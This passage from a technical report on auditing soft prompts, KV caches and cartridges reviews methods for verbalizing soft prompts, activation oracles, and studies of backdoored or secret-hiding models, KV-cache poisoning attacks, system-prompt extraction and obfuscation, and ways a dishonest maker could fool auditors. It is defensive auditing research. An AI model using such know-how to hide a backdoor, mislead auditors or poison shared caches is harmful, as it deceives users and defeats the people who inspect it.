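Patel and colleagues see a fundamental trade-off between readability and performance. The last row is poor evidence for this, because that training gave no reward for accuracy, and guessing would achieve 50%. The second row is more informative, because the prompt lost ten percentage points of accuracy and was still no easier to understand. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that perplexity may be a bad measure of readability, and they also suggest that soft prompts may have no meaningful interpretation as prompts. The experiments used small models, so the loss of accuracy could be different on current ones. *Learning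 to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill, 2026) leaves the soft prompt as it is and trains a separate model to translate it.

Some developers want their prompts to be unreadable. *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models* (2024) proposes replacing a system prompt with a soft prompt that works the same way but is nearly impossible to turn back into text. A company might do this to protect its wording from competitors, so unreadability alone is not a sign of malice.

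*Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* describes a way to make soft prompts more readable by placing them inside an ordinary sentence during training. The project page defines a prompt as interpretable if it meets two conditions. The model must be able to describe the prompt's effect accurately when asked. The prompt's internal representation must also break down into the same concepts as that of the equivalent written instruction when analyzed with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's activations into simpler features. According to the page, prompts trained this way meet both conditions. The maker has to use the method during training, so a recipient can't apply it to a finished file.

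## Having a model describe a soft prompt

Nearest-token projection reads each vector separately, and a dishonest maker can choose the words it produces. An auditor can instead have a language model process the whole soft prompt and write a *verbalization*, a description in ordinary language of what the vectors do. The base model is the natural choice because it already turns the vectors into behaviour. Verbalizations often name the task of an honestly made soft prompt, but nobody has shown that they reveal something the maker wanted to hide.

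### How InSPEcT works

Ramati and colleagues based their method, InSPEcT, on Patchscopes, a 2024 framework for copying a model's activations from one run into another so that the model describes their content in words.

1. Run the base model on the soft prompt. Every layer produces one activation vector for each virtual token. Save the vectors from one layer, the source layer.
2. Write a second prompt in ordinary text. It lists descriptions of a few unrelated tasks with their possible answers, such as sorting emails into spam and not spam. It ends with a row of placeholders, each just the letter x, one for every virtual token.
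3. Run the model on the second prompt. At a chosen target layer, replace the activations at the placeholders with the saved ones.
4. Let the model continue writing. If the saved activations work like a task description, the model should follow the pattern of the list and write that description out.

The second prompt doesn't mention the soft prompt's task, so a correct description has to come from the copied activations or from a lucky guess.

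Ramati and colleagues trained 12 soft prompts of 7 to 56 virtual tokens for each of the five classification tasks in *Prompt Waywardness*. They used Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct, and saved copies of the prompts throughout training. They scored each description by its *class rate*, the share of the task's labels that appear in it, and by ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with reference descriptions. The best descriptions named every label and had ROUGE-1 scores of 0.8 to 0.9. One prompt for film reviews produced the correct description "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative".

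Descriptions improved as the soft prompts became more accurate at their tasks, and longer prompts generally produced better descriptions. A garbled description may therefore mean that a prompt performs poorly, not that someone disguised it. These results cover four tasks, because Ramati and colleagues dropped the fifth, TREC, after finding low accuracy and bad descriptions.

The class rate is also a lenient measure, since it counts a label wherever it appears. The paper's examples of accurate descriptions include "bad, my dear, this is a great answer", from which a reader could not tell that the prompt rates films on a five-point scale.

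Descriptions of the film-rating prompts often listed only "good", "bad" and "neutral", leaving out "great" and "terrible". Ramati and colleagues suggest that the prompts had not captured the full scale, and the errors partly support this. When given the prompts, the model labelled 50.1% of the reviews that were actually "terrible" as "bad". But it labelled 43.1% of them correctly, so the descriptions had left out a label that the model used regularly. An auditor can't assume that a behaviour is absent just because the description omits it.

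### Finding biased words

The most useful result for auditors comes from SNLI, the collection of sentence pairs in which certain words tend to go with certain answers, so a model can use those words as a shortcut. Ramati and colleagues trained ten soft prompts on SNLI and changed the second prompt to ask which features the task's labels depend on. They counted the words that earlier research had linked most strongly to one answer. These words appeared more often in descriptions of the trained prompts than in descriptions of untrained ones, while comparison words appeared slightly less often.

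They also checked whether the words in a description matched the prompt's behaviour. Suppose 65% of the examples containing "outside" have the answer "entailment" (the first sentence implies the second), but the model gives that answer for 70% of them. The bias is then 5 percentage points. Bias was generally positive when the description contained the word and centred on zero when it did not. The pattern is clear, although the reported p-value of about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ probably overstates the certainty, because the data come from repeated snapshots of only ten prompts.

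This is good evidence that a description can expose an unwanted shortcut as well as the task. But the researchers started with a list of suspicious words. An auditor with an unfamiliar dataset would have to notice that "outside" matters when it appears among many other ordinary words.

### Training a translator

InSPEcT relies on whatever ability the base model already has to describe its own activations. Kongsomjit and colleagues trained a model to do it.

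1. They had a language model generate 5,500 small classification datasets. Each has five closely related labels, such as music, films, books, art and software, with 100 sentences per label.
2. They trained a soft prompt of 20 virtual tokens on each dataset, using Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.
3. They trained a copy of the same model to take a soft prompt as input and output the labels of its dataset. They kept a tenth of the datasets for testing.

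On the held-out datasets, the translator named 80% of the correct labels on average (a recall of 0.80). Its F1 score, which also penalizes wrong words, was 0.68. InSPEcT scored 0 on both measures, even after a search for the best source and target layers on a small part of the training data. But it did much better on the five datasets that Ramati and colleagues had used.

| Dataset | Recall, InSPEcT | Recall, translator | F1, InSPEcT | F1, translator |
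|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.62 |
| SST-5 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.71 |
| AGNews | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Subj | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| SST-2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Given a soft prompt for recognizing musical instruments, InSPEcT wrongly produced a request to decide whether Shakespeare or Marlowe wrote a text. That request is one of the example tasks in InSPEcT's second prompt. When the model can't read the copied activations, it may continue the list of examples, and the result can look like a real finding. An auditor should run the same procedure with random vectors to see which descriptions appear anyway.

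The translator can score well partly by guessing. The labels in each training dataset are closely related by design, so a model that detects "violin" can reasonably guess "piano". For the instrument prompt, it listed eight instruments, including all five correct ones. Guessing may also explain why it could describe some poor soft prompts. It listed every label correctly (compassion, sorrow, mercy, pity and empathy) for a soft prompt with only 41% accuracy. Kongsomjit and colleagues suggest instead that such prompts encode the right task but the base model can't perform it.

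### Tasks beyond classification

Kongsomjit and colleagues trained a second translator on 539 varied language tasks, using each task's written instruction as the correct output, and tested it on 96 others. To check whether the translator's descriptions were informative, they gave the descriptions to the base model as prompts and measured how closely the model's answers matched the correct ones. The soft prompts scored about 0.7 on this measure (ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 1) and the descriptions scored 0.22. The descriptions kept about 32% of the soft prompts' performance, compared with 13% for InSPEcT.

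The 32% figure depends on generating ten descriptions per soft prompt and choosing the one that worked best on training examples, and a recipient may not have those examples. A single description scored 0.18, about a quarter of the soft prompts' performance. Even the correct instructions scored only about 0.24 on the training tasks, so a translator that reproduced them perfectly would still lose most of the performance. Some of that loss may come from leaving out something harmless, such as the expected answer format, but a recipient can't tell from the description.

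The second translator could also write fluent descriptions that were wrong. For a soft prompt that rates films from "terrible" to "great", it wrote an instruction to label sentences "INVITATION", "RETWEET" or "INFO". Another description correctly named the labels "subjective" and "objective", but misidentified the texts as Amazon food reviews. Bad output from InSPEcT is often garbled, so an auditor can see that something is wrong. The second translator learned from well-written instructions, so an auditor can't judge the accuracy of its descriptions by how well they read.

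### What the two methods cost

InSPEcT needs no training, but its results depend heavily on the choice of layers. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 × 32 = 1,024 possible pairs of source and target layers, and most produce nonsense. Kongsomjit and colleagues needed about 25 minutes on one A100 graphics processor to try every pair for one dataset. At that rate, the search would take about nine days for their general tasks and 95 days for the 5,500 classification datasets. The translator took about three days, including training the soft prompts.

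The 25-minute search picks the layers whose output is closest to the correct description, which the recipient of an unknown soft prompt doesn't have. Picking the most convincing output instead would favor descriptions that are fluent but made up. So even to check one file, the recipient first has to train soft prompts for known tasks on the same base model and use them to choose the layers.

A translator also works for only one base model, as far as anyone has tested. But once someone has trained and released one, as Kongsomjit and colleagues did, other people can use it to describe a new soft prompt in seconds.

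### Asking the model to repeat its instructions

In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) put a soft prompt where the system prompt would normally go and ask the model to reply with its system prompt. This works surprisingly often, but the model may instead give a generic answer, such as "You are a helpful assistant", or repeat the request.

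Their method, SALVE, therefore builds the answer one sentence at a time. In each round, the model proposes 64 continuations. SALVE tries each resulting text as a system prompt, measures how well that prompt predicts the data used to train the soft prompt, and keeps the best four.

Hu and colleagues tested this on hidden traits in training data. They told a model to love an animal, then had it continue sequences of numbers. The dataset contained only numbers, but a soft prompt trained on it encoded the preference. SALVE identified the animal in 18 of 20 runs, while seven methods that search for text without verbalizing a soft prompt never did. The 20 runs covered only four animals, five runs each, so they are weaker evidence than runs on 20 different traits would be.

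An auditor could try the same request on a downloaded soft prompt, ideally with the prompt in the same position its maker used in training. An auditor who lacks the training data could generate answers with the soft prompt attached, then search for text that makes those answers likely. Hu and colleagues did not test this variant, and it would miss a backdoor if none of the generated answers involved the trigger.

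*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* tested whether a model could describe soft prompts trained for finding objects. The vectors produced nothing readable on their own, but when the researchers placed them next to a picture, as in training, the model could describe the objects it was looking for. A summary of these descriptions worked as well as the best text prompt from a dedicated search. However, the same procedure without the soft prompt did almost as well, so the model could get most of the description from the pictures. Auditors should run this comparison, with and without the soft prompt, for any verbalization method that also gives the model ordinary inputs.

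### Models that answer questions about activations

An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. An auditor can ask it about a specific concern, such as whether the model is hiding something, rather than relying on an open-ended description.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, train a copy of the model they want to examine. The question contains placeholders, and at each one the software changes the oracle's own activation **h** to

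**h** + ‖**h**‖ **v** / ‖**v**‖,

where **v** is the activation under examination. The formula keeps the direction of **v** but rescales it to the length of **h**, so that unusually large or small activations don't disrupt the oracle. Training used about a million examples, including questions about system prompts and the prediction of nearby text. For an 8-billion-parameter model it took ten hours on one H100 processor.

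Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on models whose weights had been changed to give them a secret. In one test, the model gave hints about a word it never stated. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of examining the model's internals.

An auditor could also use an oracle on a soft prompt, because a soft prompt changes the activations of a base model, and an oracle for that model may already exist. The auditor would run the same text with and without the soft prompt, subtract the activations at matching positions, and ask the oracle about the difference. Karvonen and colleagues used this method to compare original and retrained models. Their oracle could detect, for example, that a model had learned to give risky financial advice, even when the input had nothing to do with finance.

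The auditor would need to choose carefully which token positions to take activations from. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, studied a soft prompt that improves a model's mathematics. It kept 80% of its effect when only the answer tokens could attend to it, but 33% when only the input tokens could. Activations taken from the user's question might therefore miss most of what a soft prompt does. Although this result is for one soft prompt, it is a reason to include activations from the answer.

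The available oracles are also unreliable. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) found that their answers were often too vague to check, and that when pressed for details, the oracles confidently made them up. Many apparent successes came from *text inversion*, in which the oracle reconstructs the text near an activation and answers from that. With a soft prompt, the oracle might just paraphrase the user's question. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports modest improvements from training data that makes this shortcut less useful.

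Training an oracle on the suspect material can make the oracle less accurate. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) tested oracles on models that each hide a word. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model named the word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a model with the same secret named it only 35% of the time, although the information was still present in their activations. Oracles trained on models with other secrets scored 71%. An auditor should therefore use an oracle trained on the base model without the soft prompt attached.

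### How much confidence to place in an answer

An oracle's answer comes with no indication of how likely it is to be right. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compares five ways of estimating that likelihood, using four oracles on models that each hid one of 20 words.

The best method was *forced choice*, which gives the oracle all 20 words and measures the probability it assigns to each. It was right 53% to 65% of the time, compared with 22% to 43% when the oracle wrote its answer freely. Among the more confident half of its answers, at least 90% were correct. Without a list of candidates, the most reliable approach was to ask the same question 20 times and count how often the most common answer came up. Five known secrets were enough to tune this method.

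Asking the oracle to state its confidence was useless. One oracle output "100" almost every time, though only 22% of its answers were right.

For soft prompts, the candidates could be behaviours that worry the auditor, such as favouring one company or ignoring safety rules. But forced choice always selects one of the candidates, even if the prompt causes none of them. Every model in the study had a secret, so the results don't show how often the method would report a secret in a model that has none. The list needs an option for no hidden behaviour, and the auditor has to test the method on soft prompts known to have none.

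### Why an accurate description is weak evidence of safety

Suppose a soft prompt sorts news stories by topic but labels every story "sports" when it contains a secret trigger. The translator could accurately describe that prompt as "Classify the article as world, sports, business or technology", and its training rewards that answer. The correct output for each soft prompt in training was its task, so the translator was not penalized for omitting a shortcut or a trigger. Kongsomjit and colleagues acknowledge that it learns what the task is but not how the prompt solves it. Hu and colleagues likewise warn that a recovered text may reflect only the most prominent effects of the data, and backdoors are designed to be hard to notice.

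Some effects may be very hard to put into words. Zhang and colleagues' mathematics prompt closed 86.8% of the gap between a model's next-token probabilities and those of a better-trained version of the same model, mainly by making the model question its intermediate results. An instruction to question and check each intermediate result closed only 2.1%, and a longer version did slightly worse. They tried only a few instructions, so better wording might exist, but an accurate summary of the behaviour did not reproduce it.

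These methods can also miss a backdoor's trigger. InSPEcT and the translator process a soft prompt without any user input, so they can find a trigger only if it leaves a readable trace in the vectors or their activations. An oracle applied to activations from ordinary inputs examines the prompt while its backdoor is inactive.

A dishonest maker could also train a prompt to mislead the reader. Khashabi and colleagues controlled a prompt's nearest words by adding a term to the training loss, and a maker with a copy of the translator could add one that rewards a harmless description. Nobody seems to have tried this, but the translator is a neural network, so the maker could adjust the prompt's vectors by gradient descent.

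A surprising description is still useful because it gives the auditor something specific to test. If the description of a customer-service prompt mentions a rival company, the auditor can ask the model about that company with and without the prompt. A description that matches the label should change the auditor's mind much less than a surprising one.

### A test with planted backdoors

No published study appears to have tried InSPEcT, a translator, SALVE or an activation oracle on soft prompts with planted backdoors. In the closest experiment, Hu and colleagues selected training data that would subtly make a model sycophantic or malicious, and used SALVE to recover a text from the data. A second language model read that text and guessed how the behaviour had changed. For almost all of the five models, at least one of three runs pointed clearly to the planted trait, while randomly selected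 control data scored near zero. Unlike a backdoor, the trait had no trigger, and nobody had trained the soft prompts to conceal it.

A proper test for soft prompts could work like this:

1. Train 300 pairs of soft prompts on a range of tasks. The two prompts in a pair have the same length, starting vectors and ordinary training data, but one also has a planted behaviour. Include rare-word triggers, subjects that act as triggers, weakened refusals and slanted answers.
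2. Confirm that each planted behaviour works and that the two prompts are about equally good at the advertised task. Otherwise, a method might distinguish them only because worse prompts produce worse descriptions.
3. Choose the layers, questions and threshold for raising an alarm using a separate set of prompts. Keep some kinds of backdoor out of that set, because real attackers may use one that the auditor has never seen.
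4. Generate descriptions for all 600 prompts, and for random vectors. Give each description and the advertised purpose to a reviewer who doesn't know which prompts are clean, and ask whether anything suggests another behaviour.
5. Report the *hit rate*, which is the share of planted prompts that the reviewer flags, and the false positive rate. Count separately how often the description identifies the behaviour and how often it identifies the trigger.
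6. Repeat the test with prompts whose maker trained them to produce harmless descriptions.

Testing more clean prompts gives a more precise estimate of the reviewer's false positive rate. If the reviewer flags none of 30, the true rate could still be nearly 10%, at the 95% confidence level. If it flags none of 300, the true rate is probably below 1%.

An auditor needs both rates to interpret a result. Suppose a method has a hit rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 5%, and 100 of the 10,000 soft prompts in a collection have backdoors. The method would flag 60 of those and 495 clean prompts, so only about one in nine flagged prompts would have a backdoor. Of the 9,445 prompts it passed, 40 would have backdoors, or 0.4% compared with 1% of the whole collection. A harmless description would then be some evidence that a prompt is clean, but far from a guarantee. Until someone measures the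 real rates, an auditor can't say how much a harmless description lowers the chance of a backdoor.

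## Checking compressed text and stored caches

An auditor can often check a stored KV cache by recomputing it from the original text. The base model produces the cache by a fixed calculation, so an auditor who has both the text and the model can repeat the calculation and compare the results. An auditor reading a soft prompt instead starts with the vectors and tries to work back to words.

The same check works for gist tokens if the maker used a public compressor. It doesn't work for cartridges or optimized soft prompts, because they are trained, and training depends on random choices as well as the text.

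### Recomputing a cache from its text

1. Get the complete text that the maker processed, including any system prompt and the markers that the chat template adds. Get the exact base model, the number format and the position of the first token too.
2. Count the positions. If the text has 500 tokens and the cache has 520 positions, something unexplained fills the other 20.
3. Run the base model on the text and save the resulting keys and values.
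4. For each token in each layer, calculate the relative distance ‖*k* − *k*′‖ / ‖*k*′‖, where *k* is the key in the file and *k*′ is the recomputed one. Do the same for the values. Record the largest distance as well as the average, because one altered token among 10,000 would hardly move the average.
5. Compare these distances with a tolerance, which is the largest difference that honest rounding could cause.

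Results can differ without any tampering because computers round as they add, so the order of the additions matters. If a program rounds every sum to bfloat16, a common 16-bit format with eight significant binary digits, then 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 still gives 256. Adding the two 1s first gives 258. According to *DiFR* (2025), the order of additions in a language model often depends on how many requests the server is handling. With the same model, software and hardware, special routines can remove this variation, so the auditor can require an exact match. Across different setups, the auditor must allow some difference.

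An auditor can set the tolerance by running known texts on several trusted setups and measuring the largest difference between the resulting vectors. *TOPLOC* (2025), a scheme for checking that a remote server ran the right model, bases its thresholds on errors measured this way and needed different ones for 16-bit and 32-bit numbers. The auditor should then change one word of a known text and recompute its vectors. If they change by less than the tolerance, the check can't detect a changed word.

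The tolerance also has to vary by layer. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) compared the internal activations that 100,000 different prompts produce at their last token, about 5 billion pairs. No two were the same. But in Llama 3.1 8B the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer, compared with 0.62 in the last. A check with a tolerance of 0.1 would distinguish every pair in the last layer but treat some pairs in the first layer as matches.

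A dishonest maker can pass the check with any cache whose numbers fall within the tolerance, even if no text would produce them. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) found that rounding errors in bfloat16 were too large for meaningful verification and left a gap that attackers could exploit. The errors also built up as the verifier recomputed more layers in a row.

*Signed but Steerable* (2026) tested how well verifiers can detect tampering with the vectors that search systems use to match documents to questions. When verifiers recomputed compressed vectors from the text and accepted small differences, a dishonest publisher could still hijack between 2% and 100% of queries. A better method was to round the recomputed vector to the same coarse grid as the published one and require an exact match, except for numbers so close to a grid boundary that honest rounding could have gone either way.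 With carefully chosen margins for these exceptions, at most 0.16% of queries remained open to hijacking. The experiment did not cover KV caches, but operators can store those in coarse formats too, so the method may also work for them.

Auditors could also reproduce the rounding exactly. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) describes software that imitates every rounding step of a graphics processor on an ordinary processor and can verify activations down to the last bit. If this becomes practical for shared caches, auditors will not need to set a tolerance for rounding differences.

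An auditor who has recomputed a cache can often use the new copy and throw the supplied one away. Comparing the two is then mainly useful for judging the supplier, or for spot-checking a collection too large to recompute in full. For gist tokens, the auditor runs the compressor instead of the base model. The compressor is itself a trained network that could contain a backdoor, so a perfect match shows only that the published compressor made the tokens.

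### Traces of earlier text

A recomputed passage will match the stored cache only if the auditor also has the text that came before it. In the first layer, a token's key and value depend only on the token and its position. Attention then mixes information from earlier tokens into the activations, so from the second layer on, the keys and values also depend on the earlier text. The cache for a paragraph that follows a contract will therefore differ from the cache for the same paragraph after a poem.

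A cache is safest to reuse after exactly the same text, with the same model, but this is often impossible. *KVSHAREARENA* (Shi, Zheng and Lou, 2026) cites a production service that looks up documents to answer questions, where exact reuse could serve only 8% of requests. Many systems therefore cache each passage separately and join the caches as needed.

Joining separately cached passages lowers the quality of the answers even when everyone is honest. Shi and colleagues tested five models and measured how much of the benefit of having the documents remained after joining. When software corrected only the passages' positions, 63% of the benefit remained for questions about scientific papers, but only 21% for questions that require combining several documents. Methods that repair the joined caches did better but needed some extra computation.

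Two papers from 2026 show that traces of earlier text can also carry an attack. *HIJACKKV* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies services that share cached passages among users. An attacker's text placed before a harmless passage can influence that passage's cache, which another user's request may then reuse. The second user's input contains nothing suspicious, but the model gave the attacker's chosen answer 94% of the time on average. After 2,048 tokens of unrelated text, the rate was still 47%.

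Systems that reuse caches often recompute 10% to 20% of the tokens to improve quality. Zhang and colleagues tested whether recomputing more would remove the hostile influence. The table shows their results for one way of choosing the tokens.

| Share of tokens recomputed | Attack success rate | Cost relative to recomputing 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 73.0% | 1.00 |
| 40% | 54.5% | 1.84 |
| 60% | 29.0% | 2.63 |
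| 80% | 11.5% | 3.53 |

Recomputation helps, but doing enough of it to stop most attacks loses most of the savings from reuse. Compressing the caches did almost nothing to stop attacks, because compression keeps the most influential entries, including the hostile ones. Zhang and colleagues also suggest refusing to reuse any cache that differs too much from a recomputed version. They did not test that rule, which would have to tolerate harmless differences in context.

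The attack applies only to services that share caches among users and reuse them out of context. It is less of a threat when the system caches each passage alone, because no earlier text can leave a trace in the cache. Operators who cache passages this way either accept the loss of quality that Shi and colleagues measured or do extra work to repair it.

*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning* (Zhu, Jung and Szyller, 2026) describes a similar problem in systems that save a model's reasoning to help with later questions. Even if such a system discards misleading early reasoning and keeps only the final response with its cache, the cache can still push later answers towards the same error. The attack succeeded up to 79% of the time when the later question was identical, and 16% to 46% when it was only related.

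Zhu and colleagues ran a filter for malicious instructions on the saved responses, and it flagged 1% of them. When they recomputed the responses without the earlier reasoning, the attack succeeded less often for every model and dataset, but it still sometimes worked because the visible response contained the wrong answer. They recommend inspecting everything that contributed to a cache before storing the cache. They tested only one filter, so others may do better, and only models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

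In both studies, the attackers could only send ordinary requests to a service. Someone who publishes a cache as a file can change any number in it. The recipient should therefore ask for all the text used to compute the cache, not just the passage it is supposed to represent. If the maker can't provide the earlier text, the recipient can compute a new cache from that passage alone and use it instead.

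### Compressed caches can lose instructions

Some makers shrink a cache by dropping the entries that seem least important. An auditor who knows the method can repeat it and check that the results match, but even a matching cache may not behave like its source text.

*The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (Chen, Geh and colleagues, 2025) tested five cache compression methods on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. The system prompts had two parts, a task and an instruction not to reveal the prompt. When the secrecy instruction came first, the models still performed the task well under heavy compression but began revealing the prompt when asked. Several methods had dropped far more of the secrecy instruction than of the task. At the highest compression, leaks became less common again because too little of the prompt was left to reveal.

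Checking only whether the compressed prompt still did its job would have missed this failure, and so would reading the source text, which contained the secrecy instruction. The order of the instructions also mattered, because when the secrecy instruction came last, task performance fell quickly instead. Each instruction in the source text therefore needs its own test on the compressed version.

### Recovering the text when none is supplied

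If the maker provides no text, an auditor can often recover it from an uncompressed cache by searching for one token at a time:

1. Try candidate tokens in the first position and compute the vectors that each would produce.
2. Keep the token whose vectors match the stored ones.
3. Put that token in front of each candidate for the second position, and repeat until the text is complete.

The number of candidates grows only in proportion to the length of the text, because the correct tokens are already in place at each step. Guessing the whole text at once would involve far too many candidates. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* applies this token-by-token search to a model's activations and uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first. The method recovered all 100 of the 20-token prompts tested on GPT-2 Small, in an average of 28 seconds each. On Llama 3.1 8B with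 weights compressed to 4 bits, it recovered every token of the 10-token prompts tested, in about nine minutes each. In theory, it tolerates an error of up to half the distance between the two closest candidates.

In *Shadow in the Cache*, Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025) applied a similar search to KV caches made from 1,000 real chat inputs. They needed only one layer of the cache. Deciding how close a match has to be is hard, but their results improved greatly when they set this threshold using caches of known texts. An auditor with the base model can do the same. They measured success by ROUGE-L, which is 1 when the recovered wording is identical to the original.

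| Method | What the auditor has | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Token search | One layer of the cache, and the exact model that made it | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| Token search | One layer of a cache from a fine-tuned model, and only the original model | 0.87 in the first layer, 0.12 in the middle, 0.48 in the last |
| Token search | One layer of the cache, and a different model of the same size | 0.05 or less |
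| Asking the model to repeat the content | All layers of the cache | 0.42 on average |

The third row gives the auditor another reason to find out exactly which model made the cache. If the search recovers only nonsense, the maker may simply have used a different model from the auditor.

Asking the model to repeat the content takes one request, but the model may paraphrase or omit parts of it. Luo and colleagues point out that this method can still work after compression has dropped some entries, when an exact search would fail. An auditor shouldn't rely on it alone, because a hostile text could include an instruction to hide part of the text.

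The auditor can confirm the recovered text, whichever method produced it, by recomputing the cache from it. If the result matches the stored cache at every layer to within rounding error, very little can be missing. This is a big advantage over verbalizing a soft prompt, where there is usually no way to check whether a fluent description is complete.

The first layer is especially useful because its keys and values do not depend on earlier text. An auditor can use it to identify the visible tokens, then recompute the deeper layers from those tokens alone. If the first layer matches and the deeper ones don't, the cache probably contains traces of text that the maker removed, although a fine-tuned model or deliberate changes to the numbers could also explain the mismatch. The mismatch doesn't reveal the missing text, but it is reason enough to reject the cache or ask the maker about it.

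Gist tokens and similar summaries are harder to check because they have fewer positions than the text had tokens, so the search can't match positions to tokens one by one. Some compressors come with a decoder, trained alongside them to rebuild the text from the few vectors they produce. The decoder is a language model, so it may fill gaps with plausible words, and a wrong name or amount would look as natural as the right one.

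The auditor should first compress and decode known texts of similar length and kind to see how many errors to expect. The auditor can then decode the unknown file and run the resulting text back through the compressor. If the new vectors don't match the file, the decoded text is incomplete or wrong. If they match closely, the decoded text is probably near the original, though it could still be missing small details that the compressor ignores.

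### Cartridges

A cartridge has no exact source text to recover. *Cartridges at Scale* (Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert, 2026) describes making one for each document in a collection. A large model writes questions about the document, and the base model answers them with the document in its prompt. Training then adjusts the cartridge's keys and values until the base model gives nearly the same probabilities for each answer with the cartridge in place of the document.

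The tests used cartridges of different sizes on Qwen3-8B. At 100x compression, a 10,000-token document becomes a cartridge with 100 positions. The table shows scores out of 100, though each dataset has its own scoring method.

| Questions about | No document | Cartridge, 100 times smaller | Cartridge, 2 times smaller | Full document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient records | 37.5 | 77.3 | 81.1 | 87.4 |
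| Technical support notes | 21.1 | 74.7 | 75.8 | 74.7 |
| Company accounts | 2.9 | 23.0 | 62.7 | 66.8 |

The patients are fictional, so the model could not have learned about them elsewhere. The first row therefore shows that a cartridge keeps many details of a medical record even at 100 times compression. The questions were multiple-choice, and recognizing the right answer is easier than reciting the record. But anyone who receives the cartridge can use it to answer questions about a patient, whether or not they can recover the original wording.

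"100 times smaller" also refers only to the number of positions. A cartridge for an average patient record would take up about 16 MB at that compression, based on the storage figures from Hardalov and colleagues. The record itself, at 11,700 tokens, would be a text file of perhaps 50 kB, so the cartridge has room for the whole record and much more.

Hardalov and colleagues warn that someone could use cartridges to distribute disinformation, harmful instructions or private data. They add that sensitive information in a cartridge may be "difficult to audit or redact", and that it is unclear how much of it an outsider could extract. They advise applying the same content filters and access controls to cartridges as to the original documents. The filters have to run on the documents before training, since a text filter can't read a cartridge.

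Redaction is difficult because no known part of a cartridge corresponds to a particular sentence, so the maker has to delete the sentence from the document and train again. If each document has its own cartridge, the maker can at least withdraw a whole document. In a test with patient records, accuracy was 78% to 87% on questions whose cartridge was loaded and 27% to 31% on questions whose cartridge was missing. The model scored 37.5% with no records at all, which is higher than its score with the relevant cartridge missing, so the other cartridges apparently contained little information about the missing patients. This is encouraging, but a multiple-choice average could hide a few facts that did spread to other cartridges.

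A recipient who has the documents can ask the model the same questions twice, once with the documents in the prompt and once with the cartridge. The questions should include subjects that the documents don't mention, because hostile content could be about anything. Retraining the cartridge is also realistic. Hardalov and colleagues used 100 to 200 questions per document, and 10 to 20 passes over the training data were often enough to get within 5% of the best result. The recipient can then use the new cartridge, as with a recomputed cache.

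Cartridges that work when loaded alone may fail when loaded with others. Hardalov and colleagues found that separately trained cartridges scored 73.6% when the model loaded only the relevant one, but 26.0% when it loaded all 20. Training the cartridges together raised the score with all 20 loaded to 77.8%. Auditing a single cartridge therefore reveals little about a system that loads several.

### Trade secrets and the buyer's need to inspect

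A company that replaces its system prompt with an unreadable soft prompt may simply be protecting a trade secret. It may have spent months refining the original wording, which users can often get a model to reveal. *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models* reports that this has happened to thousands of commercial tools. The paper's method starts with random vectors and trains them until the model responds as it would to the secret prompt.

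The obfuscated prompts worked about as well as the originals on question answering and summarization with Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers then tried to recover the secret text in three ways.

They began with 105 requests meant to make a model reveal its instructions. Depending on the prompt, between 4 and 23 of these exposed the ordinary version word for word, and none exposed the obfuscated version. Next, they assumed the attacker had both the soft prompt and the model, and tried to recover the text with nearest-token projection. The result was about as similar to the secret text as random tokens were, mainly because most vectors still projected to the random tokens they had started from.

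The third method searched for readable text that would make the model behave the same way. It recovered fragments such as "pirate accents" from a prompt that told the model to talk like a pirate. *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models* claims protection against the first two attacks but concedes that the third partly recovered the secret prompt. The researchers consider the third attack unrealistic because an outsider would need the exact soft prompt, but a buyer who downloads the file has it. The tests also used mostly short, simple secret prompts and did not include a trained translator like the one Kongsomjit and colleagues built.

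Obfuscation hides a prompt's wording better than its effect. When the researchers asked a model with the obfuscated pirate prompt to repeat the conversation, it revealed none of the secret instructions but answered in pirate speech. A buyer can notice pirate speech in the first reply, but testing might never trigger a rule that applies only to certain customers, which is the kind of instruction a buyer would most want to read.

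The researchers acknowledge that obfuscation could conceal fraud or manipulation. They note that vendors generally don't have to publish their system prompts anyway, and they urge developers who use the method to tell stakeholders and auditors "when appropriate". This lets developers decide whether to disclose its use, even if they have something to hide.

The owner of a stored cache can keep it secret and still allow an audit. Luo and colleagues designed KV-Cloak, which scrambles stored caches with secret matrices. Their reconstruction attacks recovered only noise from the scrambled caches, but the owner can undo the scrambling exactly. An auditor with the owner's permission could therefore recompute the cache and compare it with the unscrambled one. By contrast, no key turns an obfuscated soft prompt back into text, so auditing one requires the seller to keep the original and be willing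 to show it to someone.

An independent auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement can read the secret text. The seller could still show the auditor a harmless prompt and give the buyer vectors trained on a different one. To prevent this, the auditor can run the obfuscation method, which needs only the secret text, the base model and some sample inputs, and give the buyer the resulting soft prompt. The buyer then never has to use the seller's file, and the wording stays secret, so the seller can't reasonably object that competitors would see it.

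## Testing behaviour with and without the artifact

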